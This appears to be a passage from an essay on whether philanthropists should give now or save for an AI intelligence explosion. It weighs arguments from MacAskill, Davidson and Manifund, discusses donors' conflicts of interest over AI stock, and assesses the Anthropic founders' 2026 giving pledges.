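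Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, faces this problem with money he earned at a tech start-up and put in a charitable fund. He assumes the money will stop mattering after the Singularity, an older name for very fast transformative AI, and wants to give equal amounts every year until then without knowing how many years he has. Someone with $\gamma$ at 1 who saw a 10% chance of the Singularity each year would, by the formula, spend a tenth of their remaining money each year.

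In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that large donors should invest now and give most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, instead of spending it beforehand. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then. AI workers would also let charities expand without finding and training staff.

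MacAskill estimates that a large donor might give 5% of her budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, puts the figure at 30% to 50% in its reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. If $\gamma$ is 1 and we ignore growth, giving 5% suits a donor who thinks her money has about a 1.5% chance of becoming useless each year, while giving 30% to 50% suits one who thinks the chance is 10% to 20%.

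Manifund's main argument for giving early is that other donors' money will grow just as fast, because much of it is already in AI companies. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding for a cause. If she waits until she has $10 billion, others may be giving $1 trillion a year, and she will supply 1%. Trammell's model also supports giving early in this case. His patient donor waits because others spend early, but the founders and employees of AI companies will mostly give late, once they can sell their stock, so early money will be scarcer.

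### What could go wrong while a donor waits

Let $M$ be how many times her money grows, $k$ the chance that she still has it and still gives it away, and $e$ the good that a later dollar does compared with a dollar today. Waiting is better if

$$M\times k\times e > 1$$

If invested money grows tenfold and the donor has a 50% chance of following through, waiting to donate makes sense only if a later dollar does at least a fifth as much good as a dollar today. Later donations to extinction work may do less than that. Manifund notes that charities need time to work out what to do, earn trust and learn from mistakes, and that $10 billion in 2032 can't make up for the years lost before it. A reader of the reply adds that the danger of nuclear war and pandemics may rise close to the arrival of advanced AI, so pilot factories for emergency supplies have to be built before then. Mowshowitz thinks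 late money will be nearly useless, because by then either everybody will have lost or funding will be abundant. He also objects that investing in AI companies brings the danger sooner.

In an online reply, Carol N (2026) traces the dispute to flourishing, or how good the future will be if humanity survives. Waiting until it is clearer how to influence surviving futures makes more sense for someone who thinks they differ enormously in value than for someone who mostly fears extinction.

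For a donor who wants to own part of space, growth helps only if her money grows faster than everyone else's. If it grows at the same rate, the $1 billion she keeps remains under 2 millionths of the world's wealth. The middle column of the earlier table gives a 3% chance that wealth becomes a share of space. If she would use her share perfectly and others would get only 10% of the possible value from it, keeping the money adds, on average, about 0.000005% of the value of the best future.

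Giving it to safety adds 0.01% if $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is about 2,000 times as much as keeping it adds. The two are equal if $1 billion cuts the risk by about 0.00005 points. At Jones's rate, keeping the money is about four times better, and it would look better still if people sold their shares of space cheaply. Unlike the selfish calculation, this comparison is the same for someone with $1,000, because both effects shrink in proportion to the money.

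The donor may also stop wanting to give. If there is a 5% chance of this each year, a 5% return does not increase the amount she gives on average, and if she keeps her money for ten years, there is a 40% chance that she never gives it. She could sign it over irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution, as the Forethought conversation suggests, but the foundation might then have to follow rules that no longer make sense. The will that set up the Rhodes Scholarships limited them to men, and a constitution from 2026 might look as outdated to people in 2126.

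### Donors who hope for a share of their own

A donor who plans to put a galaxy to good use someday acts like a selfish investor until she gives it away. She may be sincere, but she has a reason to find the arguments for waiting convincing, because they let her keep the money.

A donor's hopes for her own share also affect which work she supports. If she expects a large share, she needs humanity to survive, as everyone else does, but she would lose under a rule that divided space equally. She may therefore fund safety generously and neglect fair allocation, even if MacAskill is right that there is more to gain from work on allocation.

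Giving up the personal share removes only part of the conflict. Suppose a donor has promised all of her $9 billion in AI stock to charity, and a proposed safety rule would lower its price by 20%. The rule costs her nothing personally, but it takes $1.8 billion from causes she cares about. If she thinks $1 billion in donations cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, she should support the rule whenever it cuts the risk by more than 0.18 percentage points. She will be tempted to estimate the rule's benefit as lower than that, and the charities that depend on her may be too.

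Selling the AI stock would remove that temptation but would also give up the high returns that made waiting attractive. A donor who keeps the stock could let people who own none decide what her money supports. She could also say publicly which safety rules and taxes on large fortunes she would accept, before anyone knows what they would cost her.

### What the founders' pledges would settle

In January 2026, all seven founders of Anthropic pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, far more than the 10% that Alexander mentioned. Fortune (2026) reports that each founder was worth an estimated $3.7 billion before investors discussed nearly doubling the company's value. At that estimate, the pledges were worth about $21 billion in total, or roughly $40 billion at the higher valuation. Amodei wrote that he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

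If the founders keep their word, most of this money won't pay for their own comfort or their heirs'. That counters the suspicion that they are building AI mainly to get rich. It doesn't show that they are right about the risks, and people can want power or a place in history without wanting money.

The pledges would do little to spread ownership. $40 billion divided equally among everyone alive is $5 each. On these estimates the founders own about 14% of Anthropic, so their pledges cover about 11% of it and don't commit other shareholders to give anything. Each founder would also keep about $740 million, or 11,000 times an equal share of the world's wealth. If that money grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, each founder would regain their original share of the world's wealth in about 80 years.

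Promises to donate also have a poor record. Many of the richest people signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, but a commentary in Fortune (2026) calls the follow-through underwhelming. Some new donors find the choice of charities so confusing that they go back to work without donating, and others give to the first credible organisation that asks.

The OpenAI Foundation doesn't depend on pledges in the same way, because it already owns 26% of OpenAI. Ransohoff put that stake at about $220 billion in May 2026, more than five times the higher value of the Anthropic pledges. But the foundation's budget rises and falls with one AI company's stock price, and its directors decide who benefits. A founder who moves his stock to a foundation he controls also keeps much of his influence. Pledges would spread power as well as money only if the founders let other people choose where the money goes.
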